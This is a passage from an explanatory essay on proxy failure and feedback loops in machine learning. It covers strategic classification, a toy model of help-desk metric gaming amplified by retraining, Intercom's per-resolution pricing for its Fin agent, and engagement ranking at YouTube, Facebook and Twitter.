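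*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against treating performative prediction as a restatement of Goodhart's law. The loan example supports this, because the loop does harm even though the bank predicts default itself rather than a proxy and nobody cheats. When the label is a proxy, both problems occur together. A help desk could reach a stable model that accurately predicts which tickets agents will mark resolved, while customers keep giving up for the reasons described earlier.

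### When people respond to the rule

Performative prediction describes how strongly data respond to a model, but not why. Strategic classification is a more specific theory in which people change their data to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may alter his data at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people according to their original data. The Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he will alter his data if this changes a rejection to an acceptance and costs less than 2.

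"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, which studies have found to be highly correlated with success at school. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books. Suppose that students do well if their home has more than 100 genuine books and badly otherwise, and that admission is worth 2 to parents while each extra book costs them 0.04 in the same units. Parents will then buy up to about 50 books to get their child in. If the school sets the threshold at 100, families with little more than 50 genuine books can reach it. If the school anticipates this and sets the threshold at 150, only families with more than 100 genuine books will find it worthwhile to buy the rest, so the school admits the right students.

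A school that only retrained each year would do worse. After setting the threshold at 100, it would find that students whose families had exactly 100 books did badly, and would raise the threshold slightly. The next year, families would gather at the new threshold. If there were equally many families at every number of books, the increases would stop at about 125. Half the families at the threshold would then have more than 100 genuine books, so the school would see no reason in the data to go higher. It would still admit students from homes with between 75 and 100 genuine books, whom a threshold of 150 would have kept out.

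A threshold of 150 is accurate, but qualified families with between 100 and 150 books must now buy more to meet it. Researchers call the cost that a rule imposes on qualified people its social burden. This burden can also fall unequally. If books are half as costly for rich families, they will buy up to about 100, and no single threshold will classify everyone correctly. A threshold of 150 then admits rich students from homes with little more than 50 genuine books, while a threshold of 200 shuts out qualified poorer students.

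Hardt and colleagues show that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as the price of books does. For general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows a similar limit for local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time.

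The theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. In the example, every family that can profitably reach the threshold does so, and no other family buys any books. Real behaviour is rarely so abrupt. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when some people don't respond at all, the standard theory's stable models can cease to exist. They also report that the rules it recommends impose the greatest social burden of any derived from a broad class of behavioural assumptions. A school that overestimates gaming will therefore burden honest applicants for little benefit.

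### Improvement or gaming

People can also respond to a rule in the way the organisation hoped. A student who reads more because a school rewards knowledge is improving, while one whose parents buy books that go unread is gaming the rule. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study which rules encourage improvement and which encourage gaming in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020). In their model, a person divides limited effort between activities, and the evaluator sees only the measurable results.

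Suppose a teacher has an exam mark and a homework mark for each student. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour spent preparing to cheat in the exam adds 3 points to the exam mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. If only the exam counts, preparing to cheat raises the grade most. If both marks count equally, studying raises it most, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. This holds as long as each mark has between one-third and two-thirds of the total weight.

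Now suppose that an hour of either kind of cheating adds 5 points. A student can then gain 2 points on both marks by spending 24 minutes on each kind, or 48 minutes in total. Studying takes an hour to produce the same gain, so no weighting of the marks can make it the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition is that a rule can encourage an activity only if no other mix of activities achieves results at least as good for less effort. They also prove that if some rule that never penalises better results can encourage an activity, a simple weighted sum of the results can too.

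Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a better formula can't always encourage the intended behavior. A school that sees only how many books a student has can't use any formula to encourage reading, because buying unread books always takes less effort than reading them. It would have to measure something else, such as what the student can say about a book.

### Recommendations and their own clicks

Recommendation systems combine several of these channels. On a website with two equally interesting articles, 10% of visitors might click whichever is on top and 5% might click the one below it. If a model ranks the articles by recent clicks, whichever starts on top gets twice as many clicks and stays there. The click data are accurate, but they mostly reflect where the model put each article.

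In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney and colleagues simulated this problem. Their users had fixed preferences but knew them only partly, and chose items with the help of recommendations. The systems then learned from those choices as if users had made them unaided. Users came to choose more similar items than they would have under ideal recommendations, without a corresponding gain in satisfaction, and some users lost more than others. Because preferences were fixed, the growing similarity came from the feedback loop.

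*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Ray Jiang and colleagues, assumes that recommendations change what people like. In the paper's mathematical model, a user's interest in an item rises or falls after the system shows it, and the system learns from the user's response. Under some conditions, the user's interests keep moving further from where they began. A more accurate recommender doesn't prevent this, because it will keep showing users what it predicts they like.

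Both studies show what loops can do under their assumptions, but neither measured a real platform. If preferences are fixed, a platform that shows people the wrong things isn't giving them what they already want, and better data could help. If recommendations change preferences, the platform may be satisfying wants that it created, and a satisfaction survey might not reveal a problem.

A related loop occurs when generative models train on text or images that earlier models produced. Research summarised by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found that retraining can remain stable if the share of generated data is small enough. Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which successive models lose important parts of the variety in the original data.

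### Loops between separate systems

A loop can also pass through several systems that nobody thinks of as connected. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls these hidden feedback loops. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews shown beside them. If engineers improve the product system, visitors will click differently on the reviews, and the review system will learn from those clicks. This may in turn affect which products visitors choose. Such loops can also form between companies. Two investment firms' trading models, for instance, can influence each other through the market even if neither firm knows of the other.

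Such connections can make separately stable models unstable together. Take the bank with *s* = 0.5, whose forecasts settled at 20%, and add a second bank with the same customers and the same kind of model. Suppose each point on either bank's forecast adds 0.5 points to its own default rate and 0.6 points to the other's, because customers who pay more interest on one loan have less money for the other. If both banks start at 0%, their forecasts both follow

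next forecast = 10 + 1.1 × last forecast

and rise to 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4, with nothing to stop them before 100%. Each bank would see its customers' finances getting worse and might blame the economy. If either bank held its forecast fixed, the other's would settle, so a test of one model at a time would miss the problem.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The theory of these loops is much further developed than the evidence from deployed systems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant social prediction problem is performative to some extent. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* says the phenomenon is less rare than people may think, and gives the familiar example of drivers who all follow a route prediction and cause a traffic jam. Fybish and Susnjak's review covers 84 works, but it accepted mathematical analyses and conceptual frameworks as well as empirical studies,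 so that number doesn't indicate how often harmful loops occur. They also note that a loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

To show that a deployed system created a feedback loop, researchers would need evidence that its decisions made later data or later models worse. Evidence of bias isn't necessarily enough. One documented case in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) is a Dutch fraud-detection system that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities. That system could have been biased from the day the government introduced it.

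Perdomo and colleagues studied one part of the loop, whether predictions change outcomes, by evaluating an early-warning system for high-school dropout used across Wisconsin. If the warnings worked, they should have become less accurate, because schools would have helped the flagged students graduate. The evaluation couldn't rule out that the warnings had no effect on graduation, which suggests that a prediction about people can change little if nobody acts on it effectively.

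Search engines provide stronger evidence of influence. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange search results for randomly chosen users, and found that consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used this to estimate how much of a website's traffic a search engine could control. They assumed that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two positions. They then reduced the 66% effect by a fifth to allow for the weaker second position, which gave 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. The experiment shows that rankings strongly affect clicks, which many systems use as training labels, but it didn't follow a system through retraining on those clicks.

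Organisations often can't tell from ordinary records whether a model's prediction affected the outcome. If a bank's model always gives the same interest rate to people with the same credit record, the bank can't easily tell whether those who defaulted did so because of their finances or because of the rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore stress that organisations should record each prediction alongside the outcome. They note that even this may not be enough unless the predictions vary for reasons unrelated to the person, for instance through deliberate randomisation.

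## What happens when one measure is target, incentive and training label at once?

A company that uses resolved tickets only to pay its agents, or only to train its model, does limited damage. The damage can be far greater when it uses them for both and also to set its targets, because each use then passes its errors on to the others.

### Once around the help desk

The help desk described earlier has two standard replies to a common fault. Agents can offer a call with an engineer, which solves more problems, or send a link to a long manual, which gets more tickets marked resolved. Suppose agents always offer the call at first. The company then introduces a bonus for closing 90% of tickets, and half the agents switch to the manual. The other half keep offering the call because they think sending the manual is a shabby way to treat customers.

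A few months later the company trains a model on its records. Abandoned tickets count as successes, so the model learns to recommend the manual every time. Agents who would never have sent the manual to earn a bonus now send it in good faith because the software recommends it.

| Stage | Tickets marked resolved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agents always offer the call | 80% | 75% |
| The bonus moves half the tickets to the manual | 85% | 67.5% |
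| The model recommends the manual every time | 90% | 60% |

The records contained examples of the manual only because of the bonus. The model learned from those examples, and it alone spread the manual beyond the agents willing to use it.

The company reviews the model by comparing resolved rates in an A/B test, and the model scores five points higher. Managers then raise next year's target to 92%, since the desk is already at 90%. This is the ratchet effect, except that the good results are partly false. An agent who goes back to offering calls will score 80% and lose the bonus. Even the manual is no longer enough to meet the target, so some agents look for a new trick, such as closing tickets before the customer has replied. The company then retrains the model on records that include those closures.

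### A toy model of the loop

A simple formula shows how the parts combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and doesn't come from the research literature. Let *x* be the share of closures that are false, and let a round be one cycle of paying agents, retraining the model and setting a new target. Then

next *x* = *a* + (*k* + *r*) × current *x*

Here *a* is fresh gaming, the false closures that agents add each round because of the bonus. The number *k* is the part of the current share that the model reproduces. If 10% of closures in the training data are false and *k* is 0.8, the model's suggestions cause false closures amounting to 8% in the next round. The number *r* is the extra gaming that results from basing the next target on an inflated result. Each desk in the table starts with 4% of its closures false:

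| Case | *a* | *k* | *r* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Pay alone | 4% | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pay and training | 4% | 0.8 | 0 | 14.8% | 18.3% | 20% |
| Pay, training and rising targets | 4% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18.7% | 27.4% | 40% |
| The same, with half the false labels removed before training | 4% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 8% |

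The first row could describe a desk that tried a bonus for one quarter and dropped it. The model reproduces the old cheating for a while, but less with each generation. In the second row, agents cheat at a steady rate and nothing amplifies the cheating.

In the long run *x* stops changing, so *x* = *a* + (*k* + *r*)*x*, which gives

*x* = *a* / (1 − *k* − *r*)

With *k* = 0.8 and no rising targets, the denominator is 0.2, so the long-run share is five times the fresh gaming. With *r* = 0.1, the denominator falls to 0.1 and the share is ten times the fresh gaming. Pay, training and rising targets together produce 40% false closures, but a consultant who examined each part separately would miss this effect. Pay alone produces 4%, training alone produces none in the long run, and pay with rising targets but no training produces 4.4%.

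The formula also suggests that reducing what the model reproduces can help more than reducing fresh gaming. Halving fresh gaming would lower the last figure from 40% to 20%, while halving what the model reproduces would lower it to 8%.

The formula is linear, so each false closure has the same effect however many others there are. Real desks would depart from this in both directions. The formula grows without limit once *k* + *r* reaches 1, but the actual share can't exceed 100%. Customers and managers are more likely to notice when a third of closures are false than when a thirtieth are. And agents whose suggested replies already earn them the bonus have less need to cheat.

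However, a model that always picks the highest-scoring reply can increase the error instead of reproducing part of it. In the help desk example, if every solved ticket is also marked resolved, false closures rise from 21% of the total before the model is introduced to 33% afterwards, so *k* is about 1.6 for that round. The increase then stops because every ticket already gets the manual. The formula also leaves out the good a bonus can do. If a bonus leads agents to work harder and fix more faults, customers may be better off even while the share of false closures rises.

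### What speeds the drift

In the toy model, drift is fast when rounds are short, when agents add a lot of fresh gaming, or when *k* + *r* is close to 1. Several common practices create one of these conditions.

Frequent retraining shortens the round. It doesn't change the long-run share if *a*, *k* and *r* stay the same, but a desk that completes a round each month reaches in five months the share that a quarterly cycle would reach in fifteen. Frequent retraining would be useful if corrections arrived as quickly as errors, but when outcome data are slow, more errors build up before they can be corrected. For example, the first reliable sign of trouble may be that customers don't renew their contracts six months later. With monthly rounds and the figures from the fourth row, about 21% of closures are false by then, and the company has trained six models on the records.

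High stakes increase *a* because people will put in more effort and take more risk for a larger bonus. Doubling *a* doubles the long-run share. Rising targets increase *r*, and their effect depends heavily on what the model already does. Raising *k* + *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the long-run share, and going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it again.

Braganza (2018) argues in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors. If the help desk gives bonuses to the ten agents with the highest resolved rates, the rate needed to win one rises as agents find new tricks, and an honest agent falls behind even if the company never raises its official target.

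Competition between companies can also limit the harm from a bad metric. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza says that a firm whose internal indicators lead it to make unusable products won't survive in the market. Competition has this effect only if customers can tell that the product is bad and can switch to another supplier. A help desk's customers quickly notice when their problem hasn't been fixed, but a three-year contract may stop them from leaving.

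The last factor is that engineers choose which models to launch using the same signal that trained them. They usually build several candidates and keep the best. If they choose by resolved rate, they favour the candidates that have learned the most tricks, which raises *k*. A review by any other measure might reject those candidates.

### The loss of an independent check

In the A/B test described earlier, a new model raised the resolved rate from 84% to 86%. Suppose that with the old model, the desk solved and closed 70% of tickets and falsely closed another 14%. The new model's 86% could then be made up of 73% solved and 13% falsely closed, or 67% and 19%. The dashboard, the payroll and the A/B test would look the same either way, even though the new model improved the service in the first case and made it worse in the second.

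The target, the incentive and the training label agree because they are the same database column. Together they provide no more evidence than one reading, though managers may find the agreement reassuring. Jacobs and Wallach's warning about convergent validity applies here.

If the company had trained its model on follow-up calls to customers and kept the resolved rate for its dashboard, the second model would have looked worse on one measure and better on the other, and somebody would have asked why. Follow-up calls have errors too, because unhappy customers may not answer, but those errors are unlikely to match those in agents' closures. A company that uses one number for everything loses these disagreements between measures, which are often the first sign that a proxy has failed.

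Tying agents' pay to the resolved rate also removes an informal check. Agents read the model's suggestions all day and are the first to see that customers hate the manual. They would otherwise have every reason to complain, but now a complaint might cost them their bonus.

### A general theory of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose that one mechanism, which they call proxy failure, explains cases as different as monetary policy, school tests, drug addiction and the peacock's tail. Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rats' tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, and some farmed rats. People soon saw tailless rats in the city, perhaps left alive to breed.

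In the theory, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or a part of the brain, and the agents need not be conscious. Regulators use proxies because they can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every consequence of an action, and need a single scale to rank their options consistently.

John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal equally well. They add that actions serving only the proxy often seem to be easier for the agents. The proxy then drifts away from the goal unless something counteracts the pressure. Sometimes the proxy only becomes inflated, as with school grades, and it can remain informative.

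This theory suits the help desk because it applies equally to people who game a measure and to options that a system selects. The desk's human agents choose how to close tickets, and its model chooses among possible replies, which have no intentions. The resolved rate determines which agents and which replies succeed. John and colleagues also argue that drift is limited when the regulator is under pressure to achieve the goal. At the help desk, the regulator is the head of support, and that pressure disappears if the board also judges the head of support by the resolved rate.

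The theory is less useful for predicting how much drift will occur. John and colleagues describe the link between complexity and failure as a hypothesis not yet rigorously tested. Braganza told the University of Bonn that the next step is to see whether the mathematical models from different disciplines can be unified.

The journal published the article together with replies from other researchers. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024) accepts that the examples share one underlying phenomenon and offers a practical way to reduce it in one field. Other replies were more critical. One objection was that people constantly use rules of thumb, which are also proxies, and that feedback doesn't ruin them. For example, a shopper who judges melons by their sound doesn't cause melons to sound riper. The critics suggested that successful rules of thumb last because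 the parties' goals are aligned. The objection narrows the theory more than it refutes it, because John and colleagues require the proxy to have consequences for the agents, and it has none for the melons.

Critics also disputed particular cases. One reply argued that two of the biological examples weren't failures. Another argued that the count of dead rats was less a faulty proxy than part of an exploitative colonial project. A reply about universities comes closest to describing the combined loop. It described how different players push one another's proxies towards failure, so the damage can't be traced to any one of them.

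### Customer service priced per resolution

Intercom, a software company, sells a product that resembles the imaginary help desk. Its AI agent, Fin, answers questions from other businesses' customers, and Intercom charges those businesses $0.99 for each "outcome", which in customer service usually means a resolution.

Intercom's *Fin pricing* defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help and stays silent for 24 hours. Intercom acknowledges that it bills for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. It doesn't bill when a customer ignores a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* adds that if a customer asks for a person,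 and a setting makes Fin collect more information first, the conversation still counts as resolved when the customer then goes silent. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that businesses pay only when a customer confirms the resolution, which is stricter than Intercom's own definition.

The incentive role is therefore well documented, although the money goes to the company that makes the model, not to individual agents. Intercom has said that resolutions aligned its interests with its clients' because its revenue was "directly tied to Fin’s performance". Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (March 2026) reported almost 2 million resolutions a week and an average resolution rate of about 67%. At those volumes, an increase of one percentage point in that rate would mean roughly 30,000 extra resolutions a week, or about $1.5 million a year at the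 list price.

Resolution rate is also a target. Intercom's *The next leap forward for Fin* gives an average of 66% and a goal of 100%. The rate guides product decisions too. Patel (2025), in *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin*, calls it the "primary success metric" in A/B tests of a new model for finding relevant documents. An account published by Honeycomb describes dozens of such tests running at any time, each adding a fraction of a percentage point. Intercom examines answer accuracy, customer satisfaction and response quality as well, according to a case study by Anthropic, which supplies it with models.

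The evidence that resolutions also serve as training labels is weaker. Intercom announced that it would train its own models so that Fin "learns from every successful resolution". When it released its answering model, Apex 1.0, VentureBeat reported that the company had built reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes", and that these also taught the model to recognise when a customer was still frustrated. Neither statement establishes that Intercom trains on the same resolutions it bills for, including those where the customer went silent. At least two of Fin's other models, Patel's document-finding model and one that Intercom trained to rank the documents, learned from a language model's scores instead.

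Some evidence suggests that Intercom doesn't simply maximise the billed number. In *Fin's CX Model Suite*, Intercom reports 8.6% more *confirmed* resolutions for its next model, Apex 2.0. This stricter count leaves out silent customers. In an earlier experiment, Intercom found that slower answers reduced the number of conversations that reached a person. They also increased positive feedback and didn't lower satisfaction scores, so it is unclear whether customers were better served or just more patient. Intercom still went on making Fin faster, and began to account for speed in its A/B tests.

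Under per-resolution pricing, a vendor whose AI grades its own conversations earns money from each favourable grade. Intercom's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns buyers about this conflict of interest and advises them to ask how many "resolved" conversations customers reopen within 24 or 48 hours. It also reports that Fin's average resolution rate has risen from 23% at launch to 76%. Better models probably account for much of that rise, but the rate alone can't show how much.

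Clients have good reason to check resolutions, because a false one costs them $0.99 and leaves them with an unhappy customer. But they can miss customers who come back through another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a thread on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) points out that if a customer gives up on Fin and emails three days later, nothing connects the email to the "resolved" conversation. One user, whose desk handles about 2,000 conversations a month, replied that a few audits had typically found only a handful marked as resolved while the customer was still struggling. Another had occasionally seen the same thing and blamed a faulty configuration. These are anecdotes, and evidueMaker was thinking of selling an auditing tool, but the error rate in them is far below the 40% in the toy model.

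## What did ranking by engagement do on social media platforms?

Engagement means recorded user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and return visits. Social media companies use it as a proxy for how much people value what they see, and they earn most of their money by selling users' attention to advertisers. YouTube and Facebook are the best-documented cases of building a ranking system around one engagement measure, although the evidence on staff pay is patchy for both.

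### YouTube and watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted many views. A view showed only that someone had clicked, so videos with misleading titles and thumbnails did well. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives the example of a viewer who looks for footage of a punch, finds a man in his living room talking about it, and then tries several more videos. The old algorithm counted each click as a success. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended, and the number of views fell sharply. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that YouTube extended the change to search results later that year.

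YouTube explained the change in a blog post, reasoning that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. It now favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including time spent on the videos that followed. Total viewing time rose immediately, and the company took longer average views as further evidence that its recommendations had improved. But both figures measure time, so even together they couldn't establish that viewers were happier. The change did correct a real fault, because a misleading video that viewers abandoned after ten seconds no longer counted as a success.

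Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure, watch time. Some made shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, and others made longer videos to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach would necessarily work. It also told creators that more watch time meant more revenue for them, so the measure was an incentive from the start.

Watch time was also a target at YouTube. In 2012 people watched over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. The company set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours a day by 2016, more than seven times the 2012 figure, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. YouTube (2012) also tested a new feature, custom thumbnails, by its effect on watch time and engagement.

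The evidence on staff pay is weaker. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's corporate metrics guided both staff pay and how it built its recommendation system, but a journalist's summary is less informative than a pay formula. In a 2026 trial, a plaintiff's lawyer argued that Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, had profited from rising engagement because his pay rose with the company's share price. This link is indirect, since share prices depend on many other things. Goodrow replied that YouTube was designed to give people the most value, not to maximise time.

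*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a ranking model that YouTube trained to predict expected watch time. Each time the site shows a video, it creates a training case labeled 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. As *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains, a clicked case has a weight equal to the time watched, and an unclicked case has a weight of 1. For a group of identical cases, the model therefore learns odds equal to the total watch time divided by the number of unclicked cases. Because users click on few of the videos they are shown, these odds are close to the average watch time per showing.

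The invented videos below show what this training label improves and what it leaves out. YouTube shows each one 1,000 times:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Learned odds | Minutes watched per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Short repair guide | 40 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Long conspiracy video | 40 | 15 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A model that predicted clicks would rank the video with the misleading thumbnail first. The watch-time model ranks that video last, but it also scores the conspiracy video more than seven times as high as the repair guide, even if the guide helped the viewer fix their washing machine.

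Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued that ranking by watch time had the side effect of favouring conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that other media were lying kept watching YouTube (summarised by Thomas and Uminsky). In one week of April 2019, he collected 84,695 videos and found that YouTube had recommended one, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, to viewers of an unusually wide range of other channels. However, that video had only about 55,000 views. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so recommendations may explain less of that viewing than critics first thought.

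In 2019, YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work, according to Fortune. The company wouldn't say whether it had abandoned ordinary watch time. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a vendor's guide, says that YouTube now uses viewer surveys, likes and shares alongside watch time. If so, the surveys add a signal that doesn't come from viewing time, but the guide doesn't specify how much they count.

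### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave product managers a new goal. They had been trying to show users relevant content, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

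The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points for what people did with a post. The table applies some of the 2018 values to two imaginary posts:

| Interaction | Points each | Number on a family photo | Number on a divisive article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 300 | 40 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Total points | | 550 | 1,540 |

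The article gets fewer than half as many interactions as the photo but nearly three times as many points. Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

These weights had some research behind them. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KEYT. Respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction. But the survey only covered people's experience of comments before publishers had a new reason to provoke them.

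MSI was clearly a target. The feed's ranking also relied on predictions of the same behaviour, including "downstream MSI", an estimate of how likely people were to comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook's models almost certainly learned to make these predictions from records of past comments and shares, so MSI's components were probably training labels too.

MSI gave publishers and political parties an incentive to seek interactions, because posts with more interactions reached more people. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they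 were worth 480,000 points before any multipliers. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint.

Facebook researchers heard similar accounts from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties may have found it convenient to blame Facebook. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

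The change had mixed results for the company. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. These surveys were independent of Facebook's engagement figures, and their results were less favourable.

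Facebook's data scientists proposed several corrections. In early tests, giving less weight to downstream MSI reduced the spread of false content about civic and health matters, and Facebook adopted the change in spring 2020. When a team leader suggested applying it more widely, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to her memo, said the company "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant judging the solution by the measure that had caused the problem. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests of giving less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political content.

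At least one correction involved no trade-off. By September 2020, an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook eventually set the value of the "angry" reaction to zero without affecting engagement, according to a blogger's summary in *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If that is right, some of the points given to angry reactions had brought the company no benefit.

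Facebook says it tested several versions of MSI before launch and has kept revising it in response to research and users' comments, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio. It also argues that a ranking change can't be the source of the world's divisions, because some partisan divisions grew for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair objection to blaming MSI for political polarisation in general, but it doesn't rebut the narrower complaint that MSI rewarded publishers and parties for making their posts more hostile.

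Staff bonuses may not have depended on MSI. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that the bonus formula had used six factors, including user growth, increased sharing and product quality. Sharing contributed to MSI, but this doesn't show that anyone's bonus depended on the MSI score. In February 2019, Facebook changed the formula to reward progress on issues such as misinformation and hate speech. It gave the new factors no fixed weights, and its chief technology officer said there was no easy way to calculate progress on them.

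### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Internal documents can show how a company used a measure, but they rarely compare its feed with the one users would otherwise have had. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

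In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged each tweet's author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side.

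The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

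The algorithm also selected tweets that were more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and those tweets made readers feel slightly worse about the other side (by 0.17). Milli and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses and method of analysis. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave qualitatively similar results, so readers' biases probably don't explain the findings about what the tweets expressed.

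Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. The audit suggests that this extra time was a poor measure of what users wanted. They liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, and liked its political tweets less.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's version. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy if the goal is a less hostile public debate. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets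 from the reader's own side. Both results come from reordering about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Rating every tweet also differs from ordinary scrolling, in which people skip most of what they see.

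### Why longer experiments found little change

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election campaign had more reassuring results. Milli and colleagues report that Andrew Guess's team found no significant effect of the platforms' ranking algorithms on hostility between supporters of different parties between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion study found that reshares spread more political news but didn't detectably change people's beliefs or opinions.

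The results may differ partly because the studies covered different platforms and measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a particular tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured people's general attitudes weeks or months later. A tweet can make someone briefly angrier at the other party without changing their opinion of that party months later. General attitudes also depend on family, television and years of earlier experience, so a few months with a different feed might change them very little. On the other hand, three months may be too short to detect an effect that builds up over years, as in the recommender simulations described earlier.

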